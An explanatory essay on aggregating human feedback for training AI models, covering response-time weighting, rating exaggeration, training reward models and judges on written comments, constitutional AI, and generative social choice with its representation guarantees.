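People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording how long an evaluator takes to make each comparison.

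They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary *b* and the person decides. The stronger the preference *v*, the faster the evidence builds up. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1, a person's average choice is tanh(*bv*), which flattens as *v* grows, as the Bradley–Terry curve does.

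Echenique and colleagues found a way to undo the flattening by giving each choice a weight *w* that depends on the time *t* it took. Very fast choices get large weights and very slow ones get weights close to zero. For a person with preference *v*, the average weight is *v*/tanh(*bv*). Choice and time are independent for any given *v* and *b*, so the averages multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{choice} \times w(t)] = \tanh(bv)\times\frac{v}{\tanh(bv)} = v$$

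Averaging many people's answers gives the population's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. In the earlier 50–50 example, the average would correctly favor *y′*.

The method can estimate *b* from the data, but it assumes that everyone has the same *b*. If *b* varies, a hasty evaluator would seem to have strong opinions. Evaluators of chatbot responses may also spend most of their time reading, in which case a long response would make any preference look weak. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they haven't tested the method on AI feedback, because the standard datasets don't record response times.

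They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment that day and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, their estimate of the average preference reached about 0.998. The estimate from choices alone already reached 0.993–0.994, which left little room for improvement.

### Exaggerated ratings

Evaluators who know that a developer will average their ratings have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they believe it deserves. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, and nobody can bring it closer to their true rating by misreporting.

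The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far a rating is from the middle, but this also discards most of the information about how strongly people prefer a response. In the version of the 23-person election where eight people cared a lot about A and the rest hardly cared, A had by far the highest average rating, but all three responses had a median of 1.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by their standard deviation, which offers some protection against exaggeration without discarding as much. Someone who multiplies every answer by ten gains no influence, and exaggerating on one issue gains influence there but loses some on every other issue.

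People can also gain by answering comparisons dishonestly, since Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes gives people a reason to misreport. But in a comparison they can only reverse their preference, while in a rating they can also exaggerate its strength. Exaggeration is probably a smaller problem with paid evaluators who have no stake in the model than with members of the public who are deciding how it will treat them.

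## The case for written comments and principles

Comparisons and ratings only cover the responses an evaluator is shown. In the college admissions example, customers chose between responses that mentioned the Pell Grant and responses that didn't. A customer could have written, "Mention the grant if the family's income is low," which would have suited nearly everyone. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) see the same problem in the 2016 Brexit referendum. Voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, so a compromise couldn't win even if more people would have supported it.

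Comments can also give reasons. A comment can point out which words in a thousand-word answer are wrong, which a low accuracy rating can't do. *LILO* (2025) uses a decision maker's messages to guide a search for the best option. In its experiments, one message could be more useful than 8 to 16 comparisons or as many exact scores. The advantage was largest at the start of the search, when the program had the least information about what the person wanted.

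### Turning comments into ratings

Conitzer and colleagues, who thought in 2024 that developers couldn't yet train on comments, proposed using two models to make it possible.

The first model takes a prompt, the possible responses, an evaluator's comment and some facts about the evaluator, and estimates how that person would rate each response. Suppose a user asks about drinking alcohol while taking a medicine, and an evaluator writes, "The second answer is kinder, but only the third mentions liver damage." The model might estimate ratings of 3, 5 and 8 for the three responses.

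The second model learns to predict those ratings without seeing the comment. It can then estimate how a person with certain characteristics would rate responses that nobody has commented on.

The developer then writes profiles $f_1, \ldots, f_N$ that match the population the system will affect, and combines their predicted ratings into one score:

$$\text{score}(x, y) = W\big(\psi(x, f_1, y), \ldots, \psi(x, f_N, y)\big)$$

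Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, ψ is the second model, and *W* is a social choice rule such as the average or the median. The score replaces the reward model's score in RLHF.

If 90% of evaluators come from well-off families but only 60% of users do, the developer can set the share of well-off profiles to 60%. An ordinary reward model would keep the evaluators' 90–10 split. The developer also has to choose the aggregation rule *W* openly, instead of getting something close to Borda count by default.

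Conitzer and colleagues didn't test the proposal. The second model learns from the first model's guesses, so it will repeat any consistent errors in them. It also predicts the same ratings for any two people with the same profile, even if they disagree.

### Training on written reasons

Developers have since found more direct ways to train on comments. For *HelpSteer3*, another Nvidia project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 people to write comments of 50–250 words on how helpful a response was. Other people edited the responses to follow these comments. Nvidia then trained one model to write comments and another to make the edits, so that together they could improve a chatbot's first draft.

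To find out whether the comments mattered, the researchers trained a second editing model on the same edits without them:

| Benchmark | Original draft | Edited without comments | Edited with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (easy prompts) | 57.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| MT Bench (medium) | 8.98 | 9.14 | 9.12 |
| Arena Hard (hard) | 85.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 |

Comments helped only on the hard prompts, where it is probably less obvious what needs fixing. Even there, the gain was 1.9 points, not much larger than the margin of error of about 1.5 points on each score.

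Three to five people commented on each response. The researchers had noticed that outliers tended to be mistaken, so they kept only the three people whose overall verdicts agreed most. If even those three disagreed widely, the researchers left the response out of the commenting model's training data. Discarding outliers makes sense when people are looking for a bug in a computer program, but on a contested moral question it could remove a minority's view before any social choice rule could count it.

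Reasons may be most useful when people could judge a response by several standards. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, trained AI judges to pick the better of two responses. They used HelpSteer3 preferences, each with a one- or two-sentence reason from a person. One judge learned only from whether its final choice matched the person's. For the other, the researchers showed the reason to a copy of the model and trained the judge, which couldn't see the reason, to write its evaluation as the copy would. These are the percentages each judge got right, for the larger of two models:

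| Test | Preferences only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1 | 80.5 |
| Factuality | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Focus | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| Math (RM-Bench) | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Math (RewardBench 2) | 87.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3 | 82.5 |

A preference between chat responses, given without a reason, doesn't show whether the evaluator cared about accuracy, tone or length. This is different from math, where it's clear that the correct answer should win.

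The overall gain depended on a change to the training. When the judge imitated the copy at every word, it averaged 80.2, no better than with preferences alone. It averaged 82.5 after the researchers left out the 70% of positions where the reason most narrowed the copy's choice of words. They think training on those positions encourages the judge to memorize phrases instead of learning what the evaluator cared about. The two judges also learned by different methods, so the table doesn't isolate the value of the reasons.

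*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of written comments. Its AI judges write a critique of two responses before choosing one. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason, and about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore gave their judge a bonus in training when it chose correctly and its main criticisms matched a person's. With the same data and settings, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The researchers then used each judge to train a chatbot. Other AI models preferred the chatbot trained by the judge that got the bonus 52% of the time and the other chatbot 39% of the time.

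Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to estimate the bonus for examples that had none. When they gave the bonus only to examples with a human critique, the results were worse than when they ignored the critiques. A developer who lets evaluators choose their own format could have the same problem, because some would write reasons and others would only pick a response.

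A rubric is a more structured kind of written input, a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for each example in their data as an alternative to the human reasons. The rubrics were nearly eight times as long as the reasons, and their criteria had to distinguish the two responses without overlapping each other. Short reasons are easier to collect because evaluators already have to work out why they prefer a response. A model that writes a rubric from a preference alone also has to guess the evaluator's criteria, so it could produce the same rubric for two people who chose the same response for different reasons.

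### When a model misreads people

A model that interprets comments may misunderstand them or substitute its own standards. In the critique study, the researchers labeled 49 AI-written critiques as sound or flawed and asked other models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models instead checked whether the main points matched a human critique, accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but it suggests models are better at comparing a critique with a human one than at judging it on its own.

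*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares chatbot responses that a model revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made without the feedback fixed the user's problem less often, but an AI judge preferred them in most settings. Developers who rely on such a judge could wrongly conclude that comments are useless, because the judge overlooks what users asked for.

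### From principles to training data

People can also write principles that apply to every response, instead of commenting on individual responses. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model on a written list of such principles, called a constitution. Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt, and the developer repeatedly picks a principle and asks the model to revise its answer to fit. The prompt and the final revision become a training example. In the second, the developer gives another model a prompt, some principles and two responses, and records how likely it is to choose each response. The developer then uses these AI comparisons to train a reward model, in place of the human comparisons used in RLHF.

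Principles can hide disagreements that comparisons would reveal. Suppose everyone approves of "be honest" and "be kind", and then a user shows the chatbot a bad poem. Half the public might want it to give an honest verdict and the other half might want it to be encouraging. A constitution with both principles would have unanimous support but wouldn't settle which response is better, so the AI making the comparisons would decide. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that a constitution is itself a product of aggregation and that someone still has to use discretion when its principles conflict. Developers could find these disagreements by also asking people to judge some difficult cases.

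"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes the choice of its principles as fairly ad hoc. For the later Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. They used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The organizers favored statements with support across different opinion groups, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The public wrote the options, and approval votes decided which ones to use. As with a thumbs up on a response, an "agree" doesn't show how readily that person agrees with things. Favoring statements with support across groups also tends to leave out principles that divide them.

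### Writing statements for people who disagree

Generative social choice, the method that Fish and colleagues developed, produces several statements so that people with different views can each have one. Participants describe their opinions in writing, and a language model writes new statements and predicts how each person would rate them. To choose five statements for 100 people, the process works like this:

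1. Find the statement that some group of 20 people would rate most highly, going by the lowest rating in the group.
2. Add it to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that this process represents every large enough group with similar views. Suppose 20 or more people would all rate some statement at least 5, but all rate the statements they were given below 5. When the process first set aside one of these people, all of them were still available, so it could have chosen their preferred statement and got a lowest rating of at least 5. It always picks the statement with the highest such rating, so everyone it set aside at that point must have rated theirs at least 5. That contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rated theirs below 5. The same argument works for any cut-off and for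 any statement that anyone could write. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes generative social choice as the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

The proof assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. To check the predictions, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It had seen each person's written views and their ratings of four other statements, so these results don't show how well it would predict ratings from text alone.

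The process produced three statements in favor of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. The researchers asked another 100 people to rate the statements, then matched 20 people to each so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". With five statements that GPT-4o wrote in one go from everyone's answers, 78 did. Much of the success therefore came from the language model and from matching people after they had given their ratings. The full process was better at avoiding neglected groups, meaning people who would all have given the same statement from the other list at least a certain rating, but gave their own statements lower ones. The largest such group had five people under the full process and nine under the simpler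 method. Both were smaller than the 20 people needed to violate the guarantee.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a version of the guarantee that allows for errors. If predicted ratings can be wrong by β points, and the model's statements can fall short of their target rating by δ points, a group might miss out on up to 2β + δ points, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss. With both errors at one point, a group might miss out on up to three points. If the model also finds statements with only 80% of the support they could have had, a group needs to be 25% larger to be sure of representation.

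Boehmer and colleagues also found that language models tend to give short, generic statements higher ratings when predicting people's opinions. A developer who used those predictions to choose principles would probably end up with vague ones. The researchers therefore deduct up to one point from a statement that leaves out details of a person's views. Their process had higher average ratings than four alternatives on three sets of drug reviews and a public discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. However, GPT-4o supplied those ratings, and they correlated only weakly with its predictions for the same people under a different prompt.

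Fluent writers could gain influence if a model interprets their answers more accurately or gives longer answers more weight. Participants in the abortion survey wrote between 124 and 1,324 words. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize each person's views before it wrote any statements, partly to reduce bias from writing style, but they didn't measure whether this worked. The process partly limits this influence because each person counts once toward a group of 20 however much they write, but a clumsy writer may still end up with a statement that represents their views badly.

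For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the final list and on each other's statements. The organizers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough neglected group. Participants could then catch some of the model's errors, including any caused by someone hiding instructions to the model in their answer.

### Letting principles vote

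Conitzer and colleagues also suggest treating principles as voters. In one version, evaluators rank responses and rate how well each response satisfies every principle on a fixed list. The developer uses these judgments to train one model to score responses on each principle separately and another to combine the scores. When principles conflict, developers can see which response scores highest on each one and how much weight each one gets.

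Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies to the user with the bad poem, one blunt, one tactful and one evasive. The ranking is blunt, tactful, evasive for honesty, the reverse for kindness, and tactful, blunt, evasive for usefulness. Under Borda count, tactful wins with four points, against three for blunt and two for evasive. If someone adds "truthfulness" and "candor" as principles, and both produce the same ranking as honesty, blunt wins by seven points to six. Listing one value under several names can therefore give it extra votes.

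Learning the weights from evaluators' overall rankings could correct for this by giving less weight to principles that overlap. But people who care more about honesty will rank the replies differently from people who care more about kindness, so the developer still has to decide how to combine their rankings.
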